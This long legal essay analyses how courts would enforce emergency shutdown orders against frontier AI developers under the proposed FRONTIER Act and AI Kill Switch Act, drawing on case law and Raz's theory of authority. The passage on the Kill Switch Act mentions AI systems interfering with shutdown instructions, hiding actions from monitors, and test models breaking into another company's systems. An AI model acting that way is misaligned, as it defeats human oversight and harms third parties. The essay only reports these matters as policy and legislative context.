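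The ban on re-examination names only final orders, but a separate clause restricts challenges to provisional ones. It removes the courts' jurisdiction to "review" a provisional order until a final order exists, and afterwards allows its lawfulness to be reviewed only in the developer's own case against the government. A developer sued on day 3 would still argue that Congress left provisional orders open to challenge by omitting them from the ban. That argument has some appeal, because a provisional order rests on less evidence and may have come without warning, but it conflicts with the clause's limits on review.

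The developer could reply that a judge who declines to enforce an order is not reviewing it, but the Administrative Procedure Act weakens that reply because it describes a court's examination of agency action in an enforcement case as judicial review. The more natural reading is that a developer cannot contest either kind of order when the Attorney General sues. If so, a court could make the developer obey a provisional order on day 1, before the Secretary had held a hearing or made a full finding.

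It is less clear whether the ban on re-examining an order applies in criminal cases. A person who willfully violates an emergency order, or willfully directs someone else to, could face up to ten years in prison. The ban applies to "an action" under the enforcement subsection, which also contains this criminal penalty. But lawyers usually call a criminal case a prosecution, and the subsection uses "civil action" for the Attorney General's suit. An executive on trial could therefore argue that the ban was not meant for criminal defendants, at least where the order was final.

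The bill also has no clause cancelling penalties if the developer later wins its review case. An order remains "effective and enforceable" until the Secretary or the court sets it aside, so a developer that disobeyed for a month and then proved the order unlawful might still owe a penalty for that month. The developer could ask for a small penalty, since the bill sets a daily maximum but no minimum and no list of factors for choosing the amount. A judge might want to know why the developer had disobeyed, which could bring some argument about the merits back into the case, though it would affect only the size of the penalty.

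### Closing the other federal routes

Section 8 would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The rule covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, which may include an informal request such as the one that led OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. An action outside the section would be unenforceable, and the developer could immediately sue in the Washington court to have it declared unenforceable.

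This would be a real gain for developers, but whether the clause applied would depend on the government's reason for acting. If Commerce sent another letter like the June one after the bill became law, it could say that it was acting to control exports, not to prevent an imminent catastrophe. The developer would answer that catastrophic risk was a "substantial part" of the real reason, and the court would have to decide why the officials had acted. The clause does not restrain states, so it would not itself stop Florida or California from seeking injunctions against OpenAI.

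The wording creates another difficulty, because an action restricting a model over imminent catastrophic risk is unenforceable if it is "not taken in accordance with this section". If the Secretary issued a final order on day 47, two days after the provisional order lapsed, the developer could argue that the final order was not in accordance with section 8 and that no court may enforce it. The Attorney General would reply that this argument concerns the order's validity, which the enforcement judge may not re-examine.

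The Attorney General would probably win this dispute if the order was a final order. The ban on re-examination deals specifically with final orders, and the exclusivity clause provides its own remedy by letting the developer bring a separate suit. If "unenforceable" were read broadly, developers could raise every procedural objection in the enforcement case, and the ban would have little effect. Congress could remove the doubt by limiting the exclusivity clause to actions taken entirely outside section 8.

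### The AI Kill Switch Act

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Secretary would act through the department's cybersecurity agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Some covered incidents are disasters, such as unintended conduct by a system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. An incident could also qualify without harming anyone if a system had interfered with a lawful shutdown instruction or hidden one of its actions from a monitoring mechanism.

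Incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" do not count, so the agency in the hospital case, which found its danger in a test, could not have used this bill. The government may not have been able to use it against the July attack on Hugging Face either. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported the bill as a response to that attack, but the attack grew out of a test, and OpenAI could argue that all of it was part of structured testing. The government would answer that the testing ended when the models broke into another company's systems. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which helps the government, but it does not define "other structured testing".

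The bill also covers fewer companies. It applies only to those that offer the technology to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so it appears not to cover a model that a developer uses only internally. The FRONTIER Act would cover that model.

An order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. It could require the company to cut off particular users, stop the system from answering or shut it down. The Secretary would send Congress a report on the determination behind the order, but the bill does not require a written explanation to the company. The bill also sets no expiry date, so an order could last until the Secretary withdrew it or a court set it aside. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Secretary would have to make a new finding at least every 90 days.

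The company could reach a court much sooner under this bill. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request would count as refused if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington at any time in the 60 days after the order, and the text does not require it to ask for reconsideration first. It could therefore ask judges to set the order aside on day 1, when a developer under the FRONTIER Act could bring only a constitutional claim.

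The bill does not specify what standard those judges should apply or when they may grant a stay. They would presumably use the ordinary rules, which would give the company a better chance of temporary relief than it would have under the FRONTIER Act. But they might have little evidence to review, since the Secretary would not have held a hearing or compiled a record. A company that let the 60 days pass would have no stated way to challenge an order that was no longer needed.

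The AI Kill Switch Act has more detailed rules for checking compliance than the FRONTIER Act. A company under an order must preserve the model's weights and operating data, tell users about the order as far as practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it has carried the order out. The Secretary must then verify this by audit, remote data, on-site inspection or another forensic method. This duty begins only when the company confirms that it has complied, so if the company refused to confirm, the Secretary would have to rely on the bill's general powers to investigate and issue subpoenas. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act has no equivalent rules, so the Attorney General would have to find proof of a violation in other ways.

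A grace period could also weaken enforcement. A minor violation, or one that results from a technical defect, does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. The grace period suits a rule about maintaining shutdown equipment, but it also applies to emergency orders. A developer that closed its website but left a connection running for business customers could call the connection a technical defect and claim 30 days to fix it. The government would have to show that the developer left it open on purpose, or that the supposed defect was a failure to obey.

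The AI Kill Switch Act does not limit what a company may argue in its defence once enforcement begins. The Secretary could impose a penalty after a hearing, or refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a district court for "appropriate relief". At the penalty hearing, the company could argue that the order was wrong, but only to the department that issued it. The Secretary would have to weigh the company's culpability and its good-faith efforts to comply when setting the amount of the penalty.

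In the district court, the Administrative Procedure Act's default would apply, so the company could contest the order unless it had already had an adequate and exclusive opportunity for judicial review. The government would argue that the appeals court provided that opportunity, and the company would reply that the bill only lets it "request" review there and never calls that route exclusive, whereas the FRONTIER Act uses the word "exclusive" for its own court. The judge would have to settle this question before deciding whether to hear the company's expert. The judge also would not have to issue an injunction, because this bill has no equivalent of "shall issue".

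The AI Kill Switch Act would give a developer early access to a court and require the government to check that the developer had complied. The FRONTIER Act would make enforcement faster and more certain, but a developer could spend more than six weeks under a mistaken order before a court could correct it. Congress could combine the two approaches by allowing early review of provisional orders in one court and keeping the ban on re-examining orders in enforcement cases. If a developer could seek relief from a reviewer in the first week, the enforcement judge would have less reason to want to hear the same arguments.

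### Where the bills stand

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). It grew out of a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had released in June and then split up so different committees could handle its parts. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce and Science committees, and LegiScan listed no later action as of September. Obernolte said that month that he hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a vote on a combined bill in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

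Trahan is now rewriting the bill. On November 19 she released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The known change is that the update would preserve state laws that are more protective, whereas the July text would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as incident reporting. The full text was still unpublished on November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so the July bill remains the only complete public version of the emergency powers. A summary may not show whether the update keeps the ban on re-examination, since the July summary did not mention the ban.

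Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their margins at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026) reports that Frank Pallone is in line to chair the committee. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists mandatory kill switches among the ideas attracting support from both parties, but the law firm expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

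## What an enforcer decides and what it takes as given

Under the FRONTIER Act, the judge could not re-examine a final order but would still have plenty to decide. The Attorney General would have to show that someone "has violated, or is about to violate, an emergency order", and a developer could dispute almost every part of that. In the hospital case, the judge might refuse to hear the network expert and still have to consider which models the order covers, when it reached the company and whether the company could do what it required. A calendar or a server log will settle some of these disputes, but others depend on how dangerous the model is, and the judge could need the expert's testimony to resolve them.

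### The questions that remain

An enforcer has to answer six questions even if it takes the danger, the evidence for it and the choice of remedy as given.

| Question | What the developer might argue | Where the answer lies |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an order, and did the developer receive it? | The agency sent only a warning | The signed order and proof of service |
| Whom does it bind? | Another company was running the model | Ownership records and proof of who knew of the order |
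| What does it require? | "Suspend" covers the website but not business customers | The wording of the order |
| Can the developer obey it? | The developer has no means of doing what the order demands | System records and engineers' testimony |
| Is it still in force? | It lapsed on Tuesday | The dates of service, decision and renewal |
| Did the developer break it? | The model answered only the company's own testers | Server logs |

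It is usually obvious whether an order exists, but officials also make requests, which are not binding. A document that omits something the law requires is harder to classify. For example, the FRONTIER Act requires an emergency order to include a timeline for compliance. A developer that received a letter without one could argue that it was not an emergency order at all. The government would reply that the letter was a defective order, so the omission concerns the order's validity rather than its existence.

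Who is bound can depend on company structure. The bill extends an order to the developer's affiliates, but it defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary" and doesn't mention direct control. Read literally, the definition may leave out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. The government could still reach that subsidiary by proving that the subsidiary knew of the order and helped to breach it, but this would require evidence of what the subsidiary's managers knew.

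A developer ordered to shut down a model by noon on Wednesday has not violated the order on Tuesday. The Attorney General could still sue on Tuesday on the evidence of an email in which the chief executive told staff to leave the model on. Once an order lapses, the judge can no longer compel compliance, though the developer would probably still owe penalties for the days it disobeyed.

### Why the reasons behind an order drop out

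A judge who turns the password expert away may be enforcing a mistake. The best-known philosophical account of why doing so can be justified comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In *The Problem of Authority*, he describes the problem as justifying "subjecting one's will to that of another". He answers that authority is justified by the service it does for the people subject to it.

Suppose a developer has good reasons not to help amateurs break into hospitals, and good reasons to keep serving its customers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) describes Raz's view that an agency should base its order on reasons like these, which apply to the developer with or without an order. On this view, the agency has authority if the developer is likely to act on those reasons better by following the agency's orders than by weighing them itself. The order then replaces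 the reasons behind it, which Raz calls pre-emption. The developer now has a reason to do what the order requires, whatever that is, and a second reason not to act on certain other considerations for or against doing it.

Pre-emption is different from outweighing. If an order were merely a heavy consideration, a developer with enough evidence about the passwords could outweigh it. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz gives the example of two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator, who weighs their arguments and decides. If the loser then uses the same arguments against the decision, the loser counts them twice, and the dispute is as unsettled as it was before arbitration.

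Raz's theory is mainly about the person who receives an order, but it extends naturally to the enforcer. A judge who weighs the passwords again replaces the agency's opinion with a third one, usually formed with less technical knowledge and less time. The theory doesn't require the developer to agree with the order or keep quiet about it, because pre-emption limits only the reasons a person may act on. In June, Anthropic switched its models off and published its objections the same day, which fits the theory well.

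Mistaken orders can bind too. If an arbitrator's decision bound only when it was correct, the parties would have to settle the original dispute to know whether to obey. But Raz lets a party disregard the decision if the arbitrator was drunk or had taken a bribe, or if important new evidence unexpectedly turns up. He also leaves open an exception for clear mistakes, which he distinguishes from large ones. If exactly one of thirty numbers has a decimal fraction, for example, a whole-number total is clearly wrong, though perhaps only slightly. Another total might be wrong by thousands, and nobody would find out without redoing the sum.

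An order that suspends version 4 of a model but attaches a test report about version 3 contains a clear mistake, because the judge can see it by comparing two pages. The complaint about the passwords may be far more important, but an error that takes an expert two days to explain is not clear.

Some philosophers, including Heidi Hurd, object that it is irrational to ignore the facts of a case. A rule will sometimes lead to a bad result, and noticing this seems to require the thinking that the rule was supposed to replace. Raz replies that people should depart from a directive only when it is clearly mistaken, which spares them from deliberating every time. This reply is persuasive for someone who honestly wants to know what to do, but less so in litigation, where a company losing millions of dollars a day will call every mistake clear and a judge may need a long hearing to find out otherwise.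 That is a good reason to send even clear mistakes to a reviewer, provided the reviewer can act quickly.

A frontier developer can also object that it may know its model better than the government does. Raz accepts that authority is piecemeal, so an agency could have authority over one company or subject but not another. But he also gives bias as a reason for deferring to someone else, and a developer is obviously biased when it judges the safety of its own main product. His account therefore gives good support to an order based on careful testing by competent staff, and much less to one from officials who have only heard about a test.

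The philosopher Stephen Darwall makes a different point, that a client may do better by following a financial adviser's instructions even though the adviser has no standing to demand obedience. Raz answers that a power to impose duties is separate from a right to have people obey, and that his theory explains only the power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two disagree about whether the power and the right can be separated. Darwall's example matters for enforcement because even if an agency's expertise shows that a developer ought to stop arguing, a statute still has to give someone the right to make it stop.

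### A clear order and a party able to obey it

Courts have long enforced orders without reconsidering them, mostly in contempt cases. In *Maggio v. Zeitz* (1948), a bankruptcy court had ordered Joseph Maggio, who ran a failed camera company, to hand over stock he had taken from it. He did not, and he went to jail for contempt even though the appeals judges believed he no longer had the goods. The US Supreme Court held that a contempt hearing does not reopen the legal or factual basis of the original order. But it sent the case back because a court has to consider whether the person can obey now, since jail can't force someone to hand over what they don't have.

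*United States v. Rylander* (1983) shows how narrow that defence is. A court had ordered a businessman to give tax investigators his companies' records, and at the contempt stage he said that he did not have them. The Supreme Court held that he could defend himself by showing that he was currently unable to comply, but he had to produce evidence. He could not argue for the first time in the contempt case that he had lacked the records when the court made its order. A developer that thinks an order is impossible should therefore say so, and have its engineers explain why, before the judge grants an injunction.

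Clarity is the other main protection. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires an injunction to describe the acts it restrains or requires in reasonable detail, without referring to another document. A judge enforcing an emergency order therefore has to interpret the order and spell out what the developer must do, and can't simply write "obey the Secretary's order of June 1".

This requirement protected a dockworkers' union in Philadelphia in 1967. A judge had ordered the union to comply with an arbitrator's award but would not explain what that meant in practice when its lawyer asked. After a later work stoppage, the judge held the union in contempt and fined it $100,000 a day. The Supreme Court threw out the contempt finding because the order did not state what the union had to do or avoid doing.

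Ambiguity in an order does not always protect a developer. In *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a court may hold a party in civil contempt when there is "no fair ground of doubt" that the order barred the conduct. The test is objective, so a sincere but unreasonable reading does not excuse a company. A clever workaround does not excuse it either. In *McComb v. Jacksonville Paper* (1949), a company under an order to obey federal wage law invented pay schemes that the order did not mention. The Supreme Court held it in contempt and pointed out that the company could have asked the lower court what the order meant.

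These rules protect people who face contempt of a court order. The FRONTIER Act's daily penalty would instead punish disobedience to the Secretary's own order, before any judge had rewritten it more clearly, and the bill provides no defence of inability. A developer could still rely on the principle of fair notice. In 1995, the federal appeals court in Washington accepted the Environmental Protection Agency's reading of its rule on disposing of a toxic chemical but cancelled General Electric's $25,000 fine, because the company could not have known of that reading in advance. A judge could treat an unclear safety order the same way, enforcing the government's interpretation in future without penalizing the developer for past conduct.

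### Hard cases

An order to "make the model safe" forces a judge to reopen the merits. If the developer says its new filter has made the model safe and the government disagrees, the judge can't choose between them without deciding which risks matter and how much risk is acceptable. The judge also can't write an injunction detailed enough for Rule 65 without inventing a safety standard. It is better for the judge to refuse to punish anyone under such an order and leave the issuer to write a clearer one. The FRONTIER Act only partly solves this problem, because it requires "reasonable particularity" in describing the danger but not in describing the restrictions, where an enforcer needs it most.

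A new model trained on the suspended model's outputs raises a question of fact that can easily become a question about danger. Suppose 2% of the new model's training text came from the old one, and the judge has to decide whether that is the "substantial part" the bill requires. The share is small, but if it included every worked example of breaking into a network, the new model might have learned the ability that led to the order. The judge can stay out of the merits by measuring only the share of the data, because asking what the new model learned from it would soon mean comparing the two models' hacking skills. If the share is in doubt, the bill lets the Secretary avoid the problem by amending the order to name the new model. The developer can argue that the new model is harmless to the Secretary or a reviewer, but not to the judge.

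Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users as the June order required, but it could still obey by serving nobody. Inability is therefore a weak defence to an order that only forbids something. The company's real complaint is that a ban on some users has made it stop serving everyone. That complaint concerns whether the measure fits the danger, so the enforcer should not hear it. Inability would be a stronger defence if the order also required the company to keep serving Americans, because it might then have no way to obey both parts. The judge could decide that from evidence about what the company records when people sign up, without considering whether foreign users were dangerous.

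Suppose next that the developer in the hospital case installs a filter on Friday, finds that the model no longer helps with break-ins, switches it back on, and tells the judge that the danger has gone. If the order simply suspended the model, this argument is about the merits, however good the filter is. The FRONTIER Act directs new evidence to the Secretary, so Raz's exception for such evidence doesn't help the developer in court. The Secretary must lift an order once the developer meets the order's stated criteria or the danger has ended. Until then the order stays in force, even if the Secretary misses the 14-day deadline for answering an application to lift it. A developer that restarted its model on the day it applied could owe up to $140 million by that deadline.

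The same filter could be a complete defence to a differently worded order. If the order barred the model from running without a particular filter, as the bill allows, a developer that installed the filter would be complying, and the enforcer would have to check that it was there. The judge could do this without the expert if the order named the filter, but would need the expert if it only required an "adequate" one.

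The hardest case is an order that would itself endanger people. Suppose clinics use the suspended model to check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations, and switching it off at noon would leave them with no checks until the evening. The developer can comply, so it has no defense of inability. It wants to argue that compliance would do more harm than good, which is an argument about the merits. Raz's account gives a partial answer, because an order replaces only the reasons within its scope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a manager whose instruction may settle whether a task is efficient but not whether it is too dangerous to carry out. Harm to patients might similarly lie outside what the agency decided. But a safety agency's job is to weigh dangers, so it may well have considered the clinics, and the judge could find out only by examining the agency's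 reasoning.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the judge would probably have to order compliance anyway, because the bill requires an injunction once the government proves a violation. Giving the clinics until the evening would limit the order, and under the bill a court may limit a final order only after finding it unlawful. The request for more time should go to the issuer, but 14 days is far too long to wait for an answer that affects patients that afternoon. An issuer that wants judges to leave such arguments to it needs an official on call who can change an order within the hour.

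### Writing orders that an enforcer can check

Most of these difficulties start with the wording of the order, so the issuer can prevent many of them. It should require acts that an outsider can observe, set a time for each and state what will end the restriction. An agency in the hospital case could replace vague instructions with versions like these:

| Hard to enforce | Easier to enforce | What the enforcer would check |
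|---|---|---|
| Make the model safe | Stop the model answering anyone outside the company, through any channel, by noon on Wednesday | Server logs from noon onwards |
| Keep out dangerous users | Serve only the customers on the attached list | Logs compared with the list |
| Add adequate safeguards | Send every request through the filter that the agency tested on Monday | Software records |
| Do not build on the model | Train no other model on its outputs, and record the source of all training data | Training records |
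| Resume when the risk is acceptable | Keep the model off unless it completes no more than two break-ins in 500 attempts on the agency's test | The test results |

The last row makes a criterion for ending the order a condition of the order itself. The FRONTIER Act seems to permit this, since a restriction may depend on "specified facts or circumstances". A developer whose model passed the test could then run the model without waiting for the Secretary, and an enforcer could check the result without deciding whether two break-ins in 500 was the right limit. The order should specify who runs the test and how soon. Otherwise the developer will decide both, and the parties will argue about those choices instead.

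An agency that learned of a danger that morning may not know which filter would help, and the model keeps running while the agency perfects the wording of a precise order. A total shutdown is the easiest order to write and check, but it disrupts customers the most. The agency could start with a shutdown and replace it with something narrower as it learns more, as Commerce did with Mythos 5 in June.

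A precise order is also easier to evade. If it names one filter, the developer can install that filter and leave another route open. If it publishes every question in the test, the developer can train the model to refuse those questions and little else. An agency can reduce this second risk by publishing the method and the pass mark but keeping the questions secret. The developer would still know what standard it had to meet, and the judge would only need to know whether the model had passed.

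## Whether an invalid order can be resisted at the enforcement stage

An order can be precise and still be invalid because the official had no power to make it. A developer might ignore such an order, wait for the government to sue and then argue that the order was invalid. Lawyers call this defence a collateral challenge because it attacks the order outside the proceedings meant for reviewing it. American state courts disagree on whether a judge should consider it. US federal, Canadian and English courts mostly look to the statute behind the order, but they make different assumptions when the statute doesn't address the question.

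### A refusal that succeeded in Minnesota

The Minnesota Pollution Control Agency ordered the Lloyd A. Fry Roofing Company to test the emissions from its Minneapolis plant at its own expense. Fry had paid for such tests several times before. This time it refused without asking a court to review the order, and the state sued for an injunction to compel the tests. In *State, by Spannaus v. Lloyd A. Fry Roof. Co* (1976), the Minnesota Supreme Court sided with the company.

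The state argued that Fry had missed its chance to object and that an agency's order deserves the same respect as a judge's injunction. The court rejected the comparison because a legislature creates an agency and strictly limits its authority. The court quoted a treatise by Kenneth Culp Davis, who wrote that the "natural assumption" is that nobody is liable for violating an invalid order.

The court then found that the agency had no power to order the tests. Minnesota's water pollution law gave the agency a broad power to issue orders, but the air pollution law allowed orders only in narrow circumstances, such as emergencies. The agency could still test Fry's emissions at public expense. The court said that if the agency wanted to make companies pay, it should ask the legislature for that power.

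Fry might have lost if the order had been made under the water law, which makes an order "conclusive" if nobody appeals and bars anyone from questioning its validity in another case. The air law had no such clause, and the court refused to imply one. Even in Minnesota, then, a legislature can remove the defence by enacting such a clause. The decision is also less useful to a developer who argues that the agency had weak evidence, because Fry argued that the agency had no power to give the order.

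### Oregon, Kansas and the Tenth Circuit

Oregon's highest court had reached the opposite result seven years earlier. Mt. Hood Stages, a bus company, had a 1935 permit to run charter trips anywhere in the state. In 1937 it applied to take over another firm's route. The state commissioner approved the application but also, without notice, restricted the charter permit to trips that began or ended on one of the company's regular routes. The company never sued. In 1965 it ran thirteen trips that violated the restriction, and when the commissioner imposed penalties, it argued that the 1937 change was void.

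A trial judge agreed, but the Oregon Supreme Court reversed in *Mt. Hood Stages, Inc. v. Haley* (1969). The statute made the commissioner's orders binding "until set aside as provided by law" and gave companies a way to challenge them in court. The lack of notice might have won the company a hearing if it had sued in time, but it was no defence to a penalty. The court followed an earlier decision in which it had conceded that the legislature had not expressly barred such defences, but had inferred a bar from the existence of a review procedure. The Minnesota court later declined to make that kind of inference.

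A Kansas court reached a similar result for a man who had started the review procedure but not finished it. Kip Thorson kept waste tires at an airport, and the state's health and environment department ordered him to remove them. He had a hearing, appealed to the head of the department and asked a court to review the final order, but the court dismissed his case after he missed a conference. The department removed the tires itself and sued him for the cost. Thorson replied that the department had misread the law and should have held the previous owner of the business responsible.

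In *State ex rel. Bremby v. Thorson* (2009), the Kansas Court of Appeals refused to consider Thorson's argument that the order against him was invalid, and he had to pay $7,849.76. A Kansas statute lets a defendant argue that an order does not apply to them, that they did not violate it or that they have since complied. It also allows "any other defense allowed by law", but the court did not read that phrase as permission to attack the order itself. The judges added that Thorson had already had the chance to litigate the point and could not raise it again.

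The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the same approach to an objection about an agency's power. The Secretary of Labor had cited Howard Electric for breaking workplace safety rules and proposed an $8,000 penalty. Howard contested the citation before a federal review commission. The commission paused the case for 60 days, and the Secretary filed the formal complaint 596 days after the pause ended. Howard argued that the commission had lost jurisdiction because of the delay. An administrative judge rejected the argument, the commission declined to review that ruling, and Howard did not go to an appeals court within the 60 days allowed.

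When the government sued to collect the penalty, Howard argued again that the commission had lacked jurisdiction. In *United States of America v. Howard Electric Company* (1986), the Tenth Circuit held that the trial court could not consider that argument. Congress had assigned all such questions to the appeals courts, and a trial court that decided one in a suit to collect a penalty would in effect be reviewing the commission's decision.

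These cases conflict less than their general statements suggest. Thorson and Howard had each argued their point before an agency and lost. Mt. Hood Stages had not, but it had operated under the restriction for 28 years. It objected to the procedure, whereas Fry argued that no law gave the agency the power it was using. A developer in Oregon could try to rely on that difference, because the court there described the protected order as one made under the commissioner's "statutory authority". But the developer would have to overcome another passage, which bars a defence of invalidity on any ground.

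### Orders made by judges

American courts are much stricter when a judge made the order. In April 1963 a group of black ministers, including Martin Luther King Jr., planned to march against racial segregation in Birmingham, Alabama. A city ordinance required a permit. Eugene "Bull" Connor, the commissioner of public safety, had told a woman who asked for one, "I will picket you over to the City Jail". On April 10, without hearing from the ministers, a state judge granted the city an injunction against marching without a permit. The ministers marched on Good Friday and Easter Sunday, and the judge sentenced each of them to five days in jail and a $50 fine for contempt.

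The ministers argued that both the injunction and the ordinance violated their constitutional right to free speech. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that they could not raise this as a defence. They had not asked the judge to dissolve the injunction, although they had two days to do so before the first march. Justice Stewart wrote for the majority that "no man can be judge in his own case", however righteous his motives. The encyclopedia entry *Walker v. Birmingham* recounts that two years later, in a case arising from the same events, the Court held the ordinance unconstitutional.

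Stewart left room for exceptions. The result might have been different if the judge had lacked jurisdiction over the marchers or the subject, if the injunction had been "transparently invalid", or if the ministers had challenged it first and met with delay or frustration. Stewart also noted that Alabama's earlier cases had given them fair warning of the rule.

The Court had already reversed a contempt conviction in 1962, in *In re Green*. An Ohio judge had issued an injunction against a union's picketing without holding a hearing. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Walker v. City of Birmingham*, the defendants argued that only the National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency, had jurisdiction over the dispute. Green had also asked the judge to withdraw the injunction before he violated it. A developer that files a motion within hours of an injunction and hears nothing for weeks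 could compare itself to Green, although *Walker* did not settle how long a delay is too long.

Chief Justice Warren objected in dissent that Birmingham had simply copied an unconstitutional ordinance into an injunction. The ministers could have broken the ordinance and argued at trial that it was unconstitutional, but they lost that argument once a judge had repeated its terms in an injunction. An agency could likewise obtain an injunction that repeats its own order, and the developer would then have to obey terms that it could perhaps have resisted before. A developer that doubts an agency's power therefore has to raise that objection before the judge grants the injunction.

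In *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947), the Supreme Court explained that punishment for criminal contempt can stand even after a higher court sets the injunction aside, because the defendant still defied a court. Civil contempt remedies are cancelled along with the injunction, because nobody should profit from an order that a court should not have made. Suppose a judge fines a developer $2 million as punishment for ignoring an injunction, plus $500,000 a day until it switches the model off. If an appeals court then reverses the injunction, the developer could escape the daily fines but still owe the $2 million.

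### How clearly Congress must close off the defence

The Supreme Court's most important recent decision on agency orders arose from a dispute about junk faxes. Federal law lets recipients of unsolicited fax advertisements claim at least $500 for each one. McLaughlin Chiropractic, a medical practice, sued the healthcare company McKesson on behalf of itself and other recipients. During the case, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled, at another company's request, that the law does not cover faxes received through online services. The trial judge felt bound by that ruling because a 1950 statute, the Hobbs Act, gives appeals courts "exclusive jurisdiction" to determine the validity of FCC orders. This left McLaughlin with only $6,000, for 12 faxes.

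The Court reversed this by six votes to three in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corp* (2025). Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion sorts review statutes by how they treat later enforcement cases:

- The Clean Water Act, the Clean Air Act and the federal law on hazardous waste sites expressly bar a defendant from challenging certain agency actions at that stage.
- The Toxic Substances Control Act expressly leaves the challenge open.
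- The Hobbs Act and many others provide for early review but do not mention enforcement.

When a statute doesn't say whether an order can be challenged at the enforcement stage, the defendant may argue that the agency misread the law, and the judge must decide the point independently. If Congress wants to prevent this, it "can and must say so", and an ambiguous clause is not enough.

Even the word "exclusive" did not bar the defence, because Kavanaugh read it as covering only suits that ask a court to declare an order invalid or block it in advance. A judge who disagrees with the agency in an enforcement case decides only whether the defendant is liable, without declaring the order invalid. The wartime price-control law that the Court upheld in Yakus v. United States (1944) went further and also forbade any other court to "consider" an order's validity.

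Under this ruling, the FRONTIER Act's ban on re-examining final orders would probably be clear enough to prevent challenges at the enforcement stage. The other bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, has no such ban and does not even use the word "exclusive". If it became law as written, a developer that had not sought review could probably still argue in the district court that the Secretary of Homeland Security had exceeded the authority the Act grants.

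The government would reply that a safety order differs from an FCC ruling on faxes. Much of Kavanaugh's reasoning concerns fairness to businesses that had never heard of an agency's ruling, or did not exist when the agency made it. A developer named in an order can't make either claim. But the default rule, as Kavanaugh states it, covers orders as well as general rules, and it rests partly on the Administrative Procedure Act, which makes no exception for orders addressed to one company. The developer has the better argument, though the Court has not yet applied the rule to an emergency order against a named company.

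A developer that has already contested the order and lost is in a weaker position. Kavanaugh wrote that ordinary rules against relitigation may stop a party from raising the same question twice, and he explained two older cases on that basis. Howard Electric would probably still lose today, because it had argued its jurisdiction point before the commission. The Tenth Circuit's broader reasoning, that a special review procedure is enough to exclude every other court, is now hard to defend.

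In her dissent, Justice Kagan imagined a company that flies plutonium across the country in breach of a nuclear safety rule and disputes the rule only if the government catches it. She called this "ship first, litigate later". In her view, a party that knew of an agency's order and passed up a chance to have it reviewed should lose the right to challenge it at the enforcement stage, while a party with no practical chance of review should keep that right. Justice Kavanaugh answered that many companies will still prefer to sue early because waiting exposes them to ruinous liability. If Kagan's view had prevailed, a developer that ignored an order and let the review period pass usually could not have challenged the order's lawfulness during enforcement.

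Barring the invalidity defence can still leave a defendant with other arguments. In a petition in *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Tri-State Motor Transit Co* (1985), the US Solicitor General urged the Court to read the Hobbs Act as barring late challenges, but accepted that a defendant could still dispute how a rule applied to its own facts and whether the underlying statute was constitutional.

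### Canada and England

The Supreme Court of Canada heard a case much closer to an AI safety order. In 1985, inspectors at a disused mine in northern Ontario found oil contaminated with PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals, leaking from electrical transformers. After the company that owned the mine ignored letters and calls, the province ordered it in 1987 to build storage for the transformers, clean the stained concrete and seal the contaminated material in drums. The company had 15 days to appeal to an expert Environmental Appeal Board. It did not appeal and left most of the work undone, so the province had the site cleaned up and the storage built for $131,000, and prosecuted the company and Patrick Sheridan, who ran it.

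The trial judge in *R. v. Consolidated Maybrun Mines Ltd* (1998) did what the developer in the hospital case wants. He heard extensive scientific evidence and concluded that some of the order was mistaken because, for example, chipping at the concrete could release contaminated particles and make matters worse. He convicted the defendants only of failing to store the contaminated material in drums. The Supreme Court of Canada held that he should not have considered whether the order was valid at all.

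Justice L'Heureux-Dubé asked which body the legislature wanted to decide the question. She listed five clues, which are not exhaustive:

1. the wording of the statute
2. its purpose
3. whether the recipient could appeal
4. the nature of the objection, in light of the appeal body's expertise and the reason it exists
5. the penalty for disobedience

The Ontario statute did not directly say whether a defendant could challenge an order at the enforcement stage, but its purpose was to prevent pollution, which requires speed. On appeal, the Board could hear the whole matter afresh and substitute its own opinion. Whether PCBs endangered the site was the kind of question it was set up to decide. The penalty was a fine, not prison. Ontario's appeal court had suggested that a defendant could still object if the official had lacked jurisdiction from the outset. L'Heureux-Dubé rejected that distinction,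 reasoning that even a complaint that an official had no power belongs before the appeal body if the legislature meant that body to hear it.

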